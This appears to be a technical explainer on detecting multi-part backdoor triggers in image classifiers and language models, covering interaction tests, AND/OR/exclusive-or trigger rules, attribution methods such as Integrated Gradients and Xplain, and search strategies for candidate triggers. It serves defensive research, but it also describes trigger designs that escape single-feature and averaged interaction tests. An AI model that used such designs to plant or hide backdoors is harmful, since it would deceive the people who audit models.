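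If a trigger needs all three parts, f(ABC) is 1 and every other cell is 0. The three-way interaction is then 1, but every two-by-two test on otherwise clean inputs gives 0, so testing every pair would miss the trigger. The number of cells doubles with each extra feature, so later methods search combinations selectively.

Adding parts to a trigger also makes the backdoor harder to train. A model trained only on complete triggers may learn to respond to one part alone, so Huang and colleagues added training examples that contained part of the trigger but had correct labels. A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete versions that contain at least one part: 2 for two parts, 6 for three and 30 for five. With too few of these examples, a single part can activate the backdoor. In another model, GPT-J-6B, halving the number of these examples raised the success rate of "instantly" alone from 3.44%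 to 35.11%.

The attack on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, failed in a similar way when only 1% of the data carried the full trigger. It succeeded 50.77% of the time with both words, 39.38% with "frankly" alone and 0.55% with "instantly" alone. An ordinary single-feature test would have found this backdoor, so triggers designed to require a combination of features do not always require it in practice.

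### AND, OR and exclusive-or triggers

A joint trigger with two parts follows the logical rule AND, so both parts must be present to activate the backdoor. Under OR, either part is enough. Under exclusive-or, either part alone activates the backdoor, but both together do not. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on backdoors in small add-on modules for language models, describes AND attacks, which spread several keys across the prompt and require all of them, and OR attacks, which plant several triggers that each work independently.

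The table compares these rules with a purely additive pair, in which each feature contributes separately. Each value is the share of inputs that receive the target label.

| | AND | OR | Exclusive-or | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Change from inserting A into a clean input | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.3 |
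| Change from removing A when both are present | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.3 |
| Main effect of A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the main effect of A, which is the average of its effects with and without B. For AND, inserting A does nothing without B and raises the share from 0 to 1 with B, so the average is 0.5. For exclusive-or, inserting A raises the share by 1 without B and lowers it by 1 with B, so the average is 0. The main effect of B is also 0. A method that ranks features by their main effects would discard both parts of this trigger, even though inserting either into a clean image changes the label every time. An exclusive-or trigger would be an odd choice for an attacker, but it shows that a feature with zero main effect can still be part of a trigger.

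The object in the picture can also be part of an AND condition. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes some of the programme's models as having up to four triggers, each of which changed one source class into one target class. Such a trigger needs both the pattern and an object of the source class. If the test images cover ten classes equally, a trigger that always works on its source class has an overall flip rate of only 10%, which is another reason to break the results down by class.

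### Inserting and removing features

The table also shows that what a one-at-a-time test finds depends on the starting image. If the yellow square and the blue triangle form an AND trigger, inserting either shape alone into a clean image changes nothing, so the test finds neither. Removing either shape from an image that contains both disables the trigger, so the same number of tests finds both. If either shape works alone, inserting each one into a clean image activates the backdoor, but removing one from an image with both has no effect because the other still activates it.

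*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this asymmetry for experiments that copy internal values from one run of a network into another. Insertion tests whether a component is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removal tests whether it is necessary. In the paper's made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" only when both words are present. Replacing either word with a random one prevents the completion, but restoring only one of them to a prompt of two random words does not bring it back.

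Running both kinds of test can therefore identify the rule. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, 2025) prove that removal recovers all the parts of an AND but not of an OR, and that insertion does the opposite. Both recover additive parts. A part that only removal detects belongs to an AND, and one that only insertion detects belongs to an OR. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same comparison to sort connections inside language models.

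This sorting depends on comparable thresholds for the removal and insertion tests. Chen and colleagues found that when one test is stricter than the other, some additive parts end up in the AND or OR group. For example, an additive feature that changes the score by 2 points whether it is removed or inserted will look like part of an AND if the tester requires a change of 1 point for removal and 3 for insertion.

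A tester can also find part of an OR by removing features one after another without putting the earlier ones back. Removing the square has no effect, but removing the triangle afterwards disables the backdoor. This identifies only the triangle, so the tester should then start again in a different order.

Real networks are often only partly redundant, so scores, when available, can show the effect of removing one component even if another compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when researchers disable the main one, and they cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible in the scores. Similarly, removing one of two redundant triggers might lower the target score without changing the label.

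Removal therefore suits input-level screening, where the tester can remove candidates from the suspicious input one at a time, then insert the detected parts together into clean images to confirm the result. In model-level screening, the tester usually has to insert candidates together. The Xplain study, for instance, measured a joint trigger directly.

### Label changes and score changes

An interaction measured on one scale can disappear on another. Suppose there are only two classes, the original label leads the target label by 5 points in raw score, and features A and B each add 3 points to the target score.

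| Measurement | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's lead in raw score | −5 | −2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Target's softmax score | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.50 |
| Target label predicted (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The features don't interact in the raw scores because each adds 3 points whether or not the other is present. Only the pair, which adds 6 points, overcomes the 5-point lead, so the labels follow a perfect AND rule. The interaction measured on the softmax score falls between these two results because softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1.

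The rule also depends on the image. If the original label leads by only 2 points, either feature alone can change the label, so the labels follow an OR rule. If it leads by 7, even both features together can't change it. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same fact to build backdoors by editing weights directly. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and changing only the bias can turn an OR into an AND.

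These effects can cancel out in a test set. If the original label leads by 5 points in half of the images and by 2 points in the other half, the flip rates are 0% with neither feature, 50% with A alone, 50% with B alone and 100% with both. The interaction calculated from these rates is zero, even though every image has an interaction of either 1 or −1, so it is worth calculating the interaction for each image before averaging.

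Labels show what the attacker could achieve with the features, while raw scores show whether the network responds to the combination itself or only adds up two separate influences. An interaction that appears only in the labels is weak evidence of a planted joint trigger, since two ordinary features that both resemble the target class could produce it. A large positive interaction in the raw scores is harder to explain this way, although recognizing ordinary objects can also depend on combinations of parts.

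For raw scores, the best measure is the target label's score minus the original label's, rather than the target's score alone, because a patch can change the label by lowering the original's score as well as by raising the target's.

When a system returns only labels, the tester can repeat the experiment on blurred or blended images, where the original label probably has a smaller lead over the other labels. If the effects of A and B only add, each feature should start to change labels on its own as that lead shrinks. A strict joint trigger should still need both. This check is indirect, because blurring can also damage the trigger.

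### Averaging over backgrounds

So far, the two-by-two test has used clean inputs with no other candidates present. With ten candidates, the other eight can be present or absent in 256 combinations, called backgrounds, and A and B may interact differently in each. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are both weighted averages of the two-by-two difference over all backgrounds (*Faith-Shap*, 2022).

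The Banzhaf index gives every background the same weight. The Shapley interaction index first averages over the backgrounds of each size, from no other features to all of them, and then averages those results. It extends the Shapley value, a score from game theory for a single feature. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes the Shapley interaction index for A and B as the Shapley value of A when B is always present, minus its Shapley value when B is always absent.

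Averaging over backgrounds helps to detect larger joint triggers. If a trigger needs A, B and C, the interaction between A and B is 0 without C and 1 with it. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices are both 0.5, so they detect the pair even though a two-by-two test on clean inputs would find no interaction. But both indices shrink as the trigger grows. For a five-part trigger, the interaction between A and B is 1 only when the other three parts are all present, which is one of eight possible backgrounds. The Banzhaf index weights all eight equally and is therefore 0.125. The Shapley index is 0.25 because it gives more weight to the background in which all three are present.

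The average can also be zero when the features interact in every background. For example, a trigger might consist of three stickers, A, B and C, any two of which activate the backdoor. An attacker might choose this design so that the trigger still works if something covers one sticker. Without C, A and B follow an AND rule and their interaction is 1. With C, either A or B completes a pair, so they follow an OR rule and their interaction is −1. Both indices average these values to 0. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) makes the same point about the Shapley index for larger groups, using a function that switches on when the number of features present reaches a threshold.

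Fourier coefficients are another way to summarise all the cells. For n features, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, define the coefficient of a set of features T as

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

The sum runs over every possible set S of features that are present. The exponent |S∩T| is the number of features in T that are also in S, so f(S) is added when this number is even and subtracted when it is odd. With only two features,

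F(AB) = ¼ [f(neither) − f(A) − f(B) + f(both)]

which is a quarter of the interaction. Similarly, F(A) is minus half of A's main effect. With more features, the same relations hold for averages over all backgrounds. Kang and colleagues show that the Banzhaf interaction of a pair is exactly four times its Fourier coefficient.

For a two-part exclusive-or trigger, F(A) and F(B) are both 0 and F(AB) is −0.5, so the coefficients show an interaction even though neither feature has a main effect. For an AND trigger, F(A) and F(B) are both −0.25 and F(AB) is 0.25. For the three stickers, all the pair coefficients are 0, but the coefficient for the full set is 0.25, so a tester who calculated only the pair coefficients would miss the interaction.

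Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients partly because small errors in f remain small in the coefficients. An interaction calculated from a single background can amplify these errors, especially when it involves many features. But an average over backgrounds also includes inputs that an attacker would never use. Many attribution methods mask absent features, so a typical background lacks about half of the image or sentence. If the trigger works only on stop signs, many of these backgrounds may no longer contain a recognisable stop sign, and the average will understate the interaction. A sensible order is to test clean inputs first, then look at the range of results across backgrounds as well as their average.

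### Sampling error

Any interaction estimated from a limited number of inputs is uncertain, and it is less precise than a single flip rate because it combines the errors of four cells. If each cell uses n different inputs, and p is the share with the target label in a cell, the standard error of the interaction is

SE = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n]

where the sum runs over the four cells. Suppose that each cell contains 100 inputs and that 2% receive the target label with neither feature, 10% with A, 12% with B and 40% with both. The estimated interaction is 40 − 10 − 12 + 2 = 20 points. The four values of p(1 − p) are 0.0196, 0.09, 0.1056 and 0.24, which add up to 0.4552. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.067, or 6.7 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 7 to 33 points. The interaction is probably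 real, but its size is unclear. Halving the error would take 400 inputs per cell.

Using the same 100 images in every cell usually gives a more precise answer. The tester calculates the interaction for each image, then divides the standard deviation by √100 to get the standard error. Suppose that 24 images change the network's output only when both features are present, 4 change it when either feature is present, and the other 72 have no interaction. The average is (24 − 4)/100, which is again 20 points. The standard deviation is 0.49, so the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval runs from about 10 to 30. The tester can also see from the individual results that 4 images follow an OR rule, which the four percentages do not show.

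A strong joint trigger is much easier to confirm. If the rates are 2%, 3%, 4% and 97%, the interaction is 92 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points even when the tester uses different images in each cell. The standard error formula becomes unreliable when a cell contains no successes, because it treats the rate as exactly zero. With 0 successes in 100 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

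The standard error grows with the number of features tested together. With 100 different inputs per cell, it is 10 points for a pair and 14 for three features in the worst case, when every rate is 50%. Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Among the 7,260 pairs of fields in the traffic example, about 360 would fall outside a 95% interval by chance even if none of them interacted. A tester should therefore treat a pair found in such a search as a new candidate and repeat the two-by-two test on fresh inputs.

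## Can attribution scores show which features a trigger works with?

A two-by-two test needs two candidate features, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels that could belong to one. Attribution methods are an obvious way to choose candidates because they score how much each pixel or word of an input contributes to the prediction. They might also show whether a trigger depends on a second trigger or on the object in the picture. *Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) modifies an older method, Integrated Gradients, for this purpose. The modified method has several mathematical problems, and the only evidence for how it handles pairs of features is pictures. However, the same experiments also measure decoy and joint triggers directly, and those measurements are useful regardless of the method's merits.

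### How Integrated Gradients works

The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. It fails as a measure of the feature's importance wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only reason the output is 1.

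Integrated Gradients considers the whole route to the input instead of only the end point. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the score of the class the user wants to explain, i numbers the features, and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the model.

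The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. When the tester has the same picture with and without a patch and uses the one without it as the baseline, the pixels outside the patch do not change, so they score 0. The scores inside the patch then add up to exactly the effect of inserting it. Running the model once on each picture gives the same total, so the attributions only add information about how that effect is divided among the pixels.

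Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also argued that a few reasonable requirements single out their method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that the method is unique under other sets of requirements. One set combines completeness with three other requirements, including that a feature the model ignores must score 0. These requirements govern how the method divides credit among single features and do not produce a score for a pair.

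### Three weaknesses

Kumari and colleagues object first to the baseline. The formula multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that has the same value as the baseline always scores 0. With a black baseline, every pixel of a black square trigger would score 0. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, includes a test for this problem. Its example is a heart rate of 0, which is highly informative about a patient, but which a method may score 0 because the value itself is 0.

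A baseline can also give a feature too much credit. In the traffic detector described earlier, a baseline of 0 would credit the time-to-live field with the effect of the entire change from 0 to the trigger value of 66, including the part shared by every ordinary record. A baseline of 63, a normal value, would isolate the effect of the change from 63 to 66.

The next objection is saturation, where the output levels off before the end of the path. The remaining gradients should be close to zero, but in a real network they are often noisy, and the method averages them in with the rest. Left-IG, an earlier variant, addresses this by using only the part of the path where the output still changes substantially. Kumari and colleagues argue that saturation makes the method underestimate important features. Completeness limits this problem because the scores must still add up to the change in the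 output, but noise can distort each feature's share.

The most serious weakness of attribution scores for backdoor testing is that each feature gets its own score. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each represent one part of a possible trigger, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent. Both are 0 in the baseline, and the table shows the scores when both are 1.

| Rule | F | Score of part 1 | Score of part 2 | Interaction |
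|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Additive | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the AND rule, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 0.5. For OR, the gradient falls from 1 to 0 and also averages 0.5. The scores are therefore identical for three rules that a two-by-two test would easily tell apart. Any other method that treats interchangeable features equally and satisfies completeness would give the same scores, because two equal scores that add up to 1 must both be 0.5.

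Part of a joint trigger can receive an attribution score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output is 0 if either value is 0, so both features are necessary. But x₁ is smaller everywhere along the path from the baseline to the input, so it receives the full score of 1 and x₂ receives 0. The Shapley value gives them 0.5 each, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. A tester looking for joint triggers has good reason to prefer the Shapley value, because discarding x₂ would lose half of the trigger.

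### How Xplain changes the path

Xplain makes two changes to Integrated Gradients. It first adds "speckle" noise, which is random noise in proportion to each feature's value:

g = x + ε · x

Here ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the method draws again at each step. The purpose is to keep the gradients changing so that they don't saturate, and to disrupt correlations between features. Xplain then adds the baseline a second time, so that its values remain present throughout the path:

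p = x′ + α · (x′ + α · (x − x′ + g))

The attribution has the same form as before, with the gradient now taken at p:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(p)/∂xᵢ dα

For example, a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a baseline of 0 and a noise value of 0.4 has g = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Halfway along the path, p = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.7) = 0.3, compared with 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. At the end, p = 1.2, which is more than twice the pixel's real value and above the maximum brightness of 1.

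This happens because g already contains the whole input, and the formula adds g to x. Even without noise, a path that starts at zero ends at 2x instead of x, so the model processes images unlike any in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this problem for the Shapley value, whose calculation mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline, and suspected that such inputs could distort the attributions.

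The changes also don't fix the black-pixel problem. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is still in the formula, so a black pixel on a black baseline still scores 0. The noise doesn't help, because it is proportional to the pixel's value, so a black pixel gets none. Kumari and colleagues support their claim of baseline independence with heat maps of one photograph of a car, made with five different baselines. Xplain's maps look cleaner than those of its rivals, but random baselines can't show what happens to pixels that match the baseline exactly.

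### Do the attributions still add up?

Kumari and colleagues write that Xplain satisfies an adjusted form of completeness, in which the attributions add up to F(p) − F(x′), where p is the end of the path. A function with one feature, F(x) = x², is enough to test this. With a baseline of zero and no noise, g = x and p = 2α²x.

1. The gradient of F at p is 2p = 4α²x.
2. Its average over α from 0 to 1 is 4x/3, because the average of α² is 1/3.
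3. Multiplying by x gives an attribution of 4x²/3.
4. The path ends at 2x, so the claimed total is F(2x) − F(0) = 4x².

For x = 3, the attribution is 12, but the claimed total is 36. The outputs for the input and the baseline differ by 9, so the original form of completeness fails too. The formula could also be read as differentiating F(p) with respect to the original x, including the effect of x on p, but this gives 8x²/5, or 14.4, which matches neither 36 nor 9.

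The error is in the factor in front of the integral. The total change along a path is the integral of the gradient at each point multiplied by the rate at which the path is moving there. In Integrated Gradients that rate is constant, x − x′, so it can go outside the integral. Xplain's path speeds up, and in this example its rate is 4αx. With that factor inside the integral, the result is exactly 4x². Kumari and colleagues also rely on completeness to argue that any feature that changes the prediction by itself must receive a nonzero score, so that argument fails too.

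Xplain lacks completeness, but it gives different scores to the three rules in the earlier table. With no noise, each part of the AND trigger scores 2/3, each part of the OR trigger scores 1/3, and each part of the additive pair scores 1/2. These scores don't identify a joint trigger, because an unusually large total could come from an interaction or from a curved response to a single feature. The scores for AND add up to 4/3 of the real change in the output, but the only feature in the x² example also scores 4/3 of the real change.

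### The score for pairs of features

Xplain has a separate calculation, which its authors call sensitivity analysis, for measuring how two features are related. It starts by dividing each attribution by the value of the feature to get its sensitivity:

Sᵢ = Aᵢ / xᵢ

It then computes a quantity called R², which is supposed to be the share of the variance in one feature's sensitivity that the other's can explain:

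R² = cov(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) / (var(Sᵢ) · var(Sⱼ))

The final score combines R² with two comparisons of the sensitivities. Cosine similarity measures whether they point in the same direction, and Euclidean distance measures how far apart they are:

score = cosine similarity · R² + distance · (1 − R²)

Dividing by xᵢ fails when a feature's value is 0. With a zero baseline, a program could avoid the division by using the average gradient directly, because dividing by xᵢ only undoes the earlier multiplication by xᵢ. With any other baseline, the division makes the sensitivity depend on the baseline again.

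Kumari and colleagues also do not specify which values the variances are computed over. A variance needs several values, but one image gives only one sensitivity per feature. The values could come from repeated draws of the noise, different images or groups of pixels. Someone reproducing the method would have to choose, and each choice would measure a different kind of variation.

The printed formula for R² is missing a square. The numerator should be the square of the covariance, which keeps R² between 0 and 1 and independent of the units. Suppose two sensitivities have variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3. The correct value is 3² / (4 × 9) = 0.25, but the printed formula gives 3 / 36 = 0.083. If every sensitivity is ten times smaller, the variances are 0.04 and 0.09 and the covariance is 0.03. The correct value is still 0.25, but the printed formula gives 8.3. The weight 1 − R² is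 then negative, so a larger distance lowers the score instead of raising it. This may be a printing error that isn't in the code.

Even with the correct R², the final score adds a similarity to a distance. For example, the sensitivities measured on three images might be (1, 2, 3) for feature A, (1, 2, 3) for B and (3, 0, 3) for C. A and B are identical, so their cosine similarity and R² are both 1, their distance is 0 and their score is 1. A and C have a covariance of 0, so their R² is 0 and their score is their distance, 2.8. The unrelated pair therefore gets the higher score, and multiplying all the sensitivities by 10 would raise that score to 28 while leaving the score for A and B at 1.

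A more basic problem is that the R² between two features' sensitivities can depend on how the features vary together in the test images, rather than on how the model combines them. For the joint function F = x₁x₂, with a zero baseline and no noise, Xplain gives sensitivities S₁ = 2x₂/3 and S₂ = 2x₁/3, so the correct R² between them is the same as that between x₂ and x₁ in the test images. If the tester varies the brightness of two patches independently, R² will be close to 0 even though the model responds only to the combination. For F = x₁² + x₂², which has no interaction, S₁ = 4x₁/3 and S₂ = 4x₂/3, so R² is high whenever the two inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are.

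### Decoy and joint triggers

Kumari and colleagues compared Xplain with Integrated Gradients and three of its variants, first on three untampered ResNet image classifiers. In some tests, they started with a blurred image, restored the pixels in order of attribution and measured how soon the model recognised the object. In others, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first. Xplain had the best result in all twelve combinations of test and model, although some margins were small (e.g. 75.9 compared with 75.8). This is reasonable evidence that Xplain ranks the pixels of ordinary objects well, but the models had no triggers, so these tests don't show whether it ranks trigger pixels well.

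They then planted triggers such as crosses and stars, covering either 0.45% or 0.9% of the image. One of their models had a decoy trigger. To create it, they trained the model on correctly labeled images with and without a decoy patch, and on poisoned images containing both the decoy and a true trigger. With small patches, the decoy produced the target label in 0.02% of cases and the true trigger in 98.35%. With larger patches, the figures were 0.04% and 99.17%. Accuracy on clean images was about 81% in both versions.

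These rates show that the decoy has no effect by itself, but not whether it contributes to the backdoor. All the poisoned training images contained both patches, so the model could have learned to require both. Kumari and colleagues do not say whether the test images for the true trigger also contained the decoy. A full two-by-two test would settle this by measuring the true trigger's effect with and without the decoy.

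In another model, either patch was harmless alone and only the pair was meant to change the label. The first small patch produced the target label in 2.42% of cases, the second in 3.39%, and both together in 98.94%. The interaction formula from the previous section gives

98.94 − 2.42 − 3.39 + f(neither) = 93.13 + f(neither)

The rate with neither patch is not given, but it can't be negative, so the interaction is at least 93.13 percentage points. If 1% of clean images received the target label, it would be 94.13 points. The larger patches had rates of 2.21% and 3.13% alone and 97.43% together, so their interaction is at least 92.09 points. Both results are close to a perfect AND rule, and a tester could have obtained them without access to gradients.

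The evidence that Xplain can find such relationships is much weaker. Kumari and colleagues report that the other methods gave the decoy too much importance, and that only Xplain correctly identified the relationship between the two parts of the joint trigger. They base this on inspecting heat maps, which for the sensitivity score show how strongly the highest-scoring pixel is related to the others. They don't report how often the score identified a joint trigger, how often it linked unrelated features, or what values it takes in an untampered model. A tester would therefore have no basis for choosing a threshold.

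The maps are also open to interpretation. When an image contained one trigger, Integrated Gradients and Left-IG highlighted it more effectively than Xplain, which gave more weight to the surrounding object. Kumari and colleagues consider this a strength of Xplain because they believe the trigger works through its links with the rest of the picture. But if a trigger works on any background, a map confined to the trigger is better.

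They illustrate the idea of links with the example of a trigger that changes "tree" to "forest" in the top right corner but stops working in the bottom right corner. They think moving the trigger breaks its link with the tree. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the trigger's position along with its appearance, as the face-recognition model studied by Pasquini and Böhme seems to have done to some extent. To distinguish these explanations, a tester could keep the trigger in the top right corner and replace the tree with other objects. If the model still answered "forest", the trigger would not depend on the tree.

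Xplain was also applied to a model that answers written questions about pictures. Xplain's map highlighted the words "cat" and "fox" at the end of a question, while Integrated Gradients highlighted only the beginning. This is again a single example, with no error rates.

### Planted backdoors as a test of attribution

Researchers have also used backdoors to evaluate attribution methods. Nobody knows which pixels a model used to classify an ordinary photograph. In a backdoored model, though, the trigger changes the label, so a good method should highlight it.

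Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested seven attribution methods, not including Integrated Gradients, on 36 backdoored image classifiers, using 100 test images. They drew a box around the region each method highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger, dividing the area shared by the box and the trigger by the total area they covered. They also replaced the contents of the box with pixels from the original clean image and counted how often the classifier went back to the correct label. This tests removal under ideal conditions, since a tester with a suspicious image rarely has a clean copy.

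The two measures can disagree sharply. On ResNet-50 with a 20-by-20 trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an overlap of only 0.16, but restoring its region brought back the correct label every time because the region, though far too big, contained the whole trigger. On VGG-16 with a 40-by-40 trigger, the overlap was almost the same at 0.17, but the correct label returned in only 13% of cases because Grad-CAM highlighted a small area inside the trigger. For a paste test, a region that is too small is a more serious failure than one that is too big.

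LIME, which hides random parts of the image many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, restored the correct label most often. It had the best restoration rate on 14 of the 18 models that had several triggers, each with its own target label. But on VGG-16 models with a trigger in the corner, even LIME's rate fell as the trigger grew, from 98% for a 20-by-20 square to 75% at 40 by 40 and 60% at 60 by 60. Lin and colleagues could not test joint triggers, because their method draws one box around everything highlighted, which works only for a single trigger.

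These rankings depend heavily on how one measures the overlap. Ya, Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation on smaller images with three corrections in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (2024). They ignored the sign of the scores for all methods instead of only some, selected as many pixels as the trigger contained instead of using a fixed threshold, and compared those pixels with the trigger directly instead of drawing a box. On CIFAR-10, LIME's average rank among the seven methods improved from 6.25 to 1.00. For one trigger, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979 on the same model.

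The corrected procedure is fairer to the methods, but it uses the trigger's size, which a tester does not know. A tester who kept too many or too few pixels would get a worse region from the same scores, so LIME's overlap of 0.979 is close to the best it could do in practice.

Ya and colleagues found a more basic problem with using the planted trigger as the right answer. Starting from 1,000 random patterns, they searched each backdoored model for other patterns that produced the target label. They found many that worked at least as well as the planted trigger but were in quite different places. When they inserted three of these alternative triggers into CIFAR-10 images, LIME's overlap was between 0.07 and 0.31, compared with at least 0.96 for the planted ones. LIME may still have been right, because a model may respond to only part of a pattern, and a method that highlights just that part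 would get a low score.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines an alternative trigger as any change to the input that leads to the same region of the network's internal representation as the original trigger. By this definition, a planted trigger is only one of several ways to activate a backdoor. Testers can still use the planted trigger to evaluate an attribution method, but they should first check which parts of it are necessary to activate the backdoor.

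Ya and colleagues instead trained their models not to respond to alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of alternatives they found that overlapped sufficiently with the planted trigger from 42% to 100%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 91.73% to 78.33%, which is acceptable for a model used only to test attribution methods. On these models, LIME ranked first, hiding a sliding window second and removing groups of pixels third, on both datasets. All three methods change the input and observe the output, much like the paste test, while the four lower-ranked methods use gradients.

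None of these rankings covers pairs of features. XAI-Units is better suited to that question because Lee and colleagues build small networks by hand, so they know exactly how the inputs combine. Their tests include AND, OR and a model in which one feature determines the weight of another, as when the importance of salary in a credit score depends on age. They also include a text test with an inserted trigger. A method for detecting joint triggers should pass tests like these before anyone uses it on a model whose rules are unknown.

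### Checking attributions by intervention

Newer work on language models mostly uses attribution to find candidate triggers. *Patcher* (2026) starts with a prompt reported as suspicious and measures how strongly the likelihood of the model's response depends on each token (a word or piece of a word). It then divides the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring tokens as trigger candidates. This needs no manual threshold, but any prompt divided this way will have a high-scoring group, so finding candidates is not evidence of a backdoor.

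*MetaBackdoor* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to two kinds of trigger. When the trigger was the token "cf" at the start of the text, the scores concentrated on that token. When the trigger was the length of the input, the scores spread over the region around and after the point where the text became long enough to activate the backdoor, and no single token stood out. *MetaBackdoor* describes attribution as only correlational and uses it to choose which controlled experiments to run next.

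Recognising a trigger and acting on it can be very different, even inside the network. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt ends with a certain Latin-sounding phrase. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They first looked for features that were active only on triggered prompts. Then they switched features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and activated them on ordinary prompts to see whether the language changed.

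In one comparison on the model with 8 billion parameters, the best detecting features for French and German had the same F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means perfect detection. Activating a feature could make the model switch to French on 95% of ordinary prompts, but to German on only 7%. Switching off the selected features reduced the rate of French on triggered prompts by 38 percentage points and the rate of German by 2. Antoun and colleagues think German was harder to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training data. Judged by detection scores alone, the two sets of features would have seemed equally important. The same could happen with a decoy, which a model learns to recognise but which does not change the label.

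*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) measures false alarms on harmless triggers in the related task of finding the training examples that taught a model its backdoor. The backdoor needs both a trigger and a certain kind of prompt, and some training examples contain the trigger but are benign. One method, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples, selected these benign examples about twice as often as random choice (0.212 compared with 0.102). Another method, TracIn, had a false positive rate of 0.029 on them when it tracked the loss on the whole response, but only 0.001 when it tracked the raw score of the answer. Removing the top 10% of examples selected by the raw-score version and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. A similar test of Xplain would count how often its score links a decoy to the true trigger, then remove the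 decoy to see whether the label changes.

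## How can many combinations be searched without testing them all?

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate features. The traffic detector's 121 fields gave 7,260 pairs, but 1,000 candidates form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Inserting each of those 499,500 pairs separately into 100 clean inputs would take nearly 50 million model runs. However, one input can contain many candidates at once, so a single run can test thousands of pairs. The amount of computation a search needs often depends less on the number of pairs than on how many values each feature can take and how many parts the trigger has.

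### Searching by halves

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate words and suspects that two of them form a joint trigger. A random half of the words contains both trigger words about one time in four, so the tester would need to try four random halves on average to activate the backdoor. The chance of missing it after 16 tries is about 1% (0.75¹⁶).

The next step is to find the two parts within the half that worked. Cutting it in two may fail, because the parts can end up on different sides and neither side then activates the backdoor. It is safer to put the candidates in a fixed order and look for the shortest run from the start of the list that still works. The last candidate in that run must be one of the parts. The tester keeps it in place and searches the earlier candidates for the other part in the same way. Here is the procedure for eight candidates when the trigger consists of C and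 F:

| Test | Candidates inserted | Backdoor active? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E F G H | Yes | The list contains a trigger |
| 2 | A B C D | No | The later part is E, F, G or H |
| 3 | A B C D E F | Yes | The later part is E or F |
| 4 | A B C D E | No | The later part is F |
| 5 | A B C F | Yes | The other part is A, B or C |
| 6 | A B F | No | The other part is C |

This takes six tests instead of 28. With 500 candidates, each of the two searches takes about nine tests. Each additional part in the trigger adds one more search.

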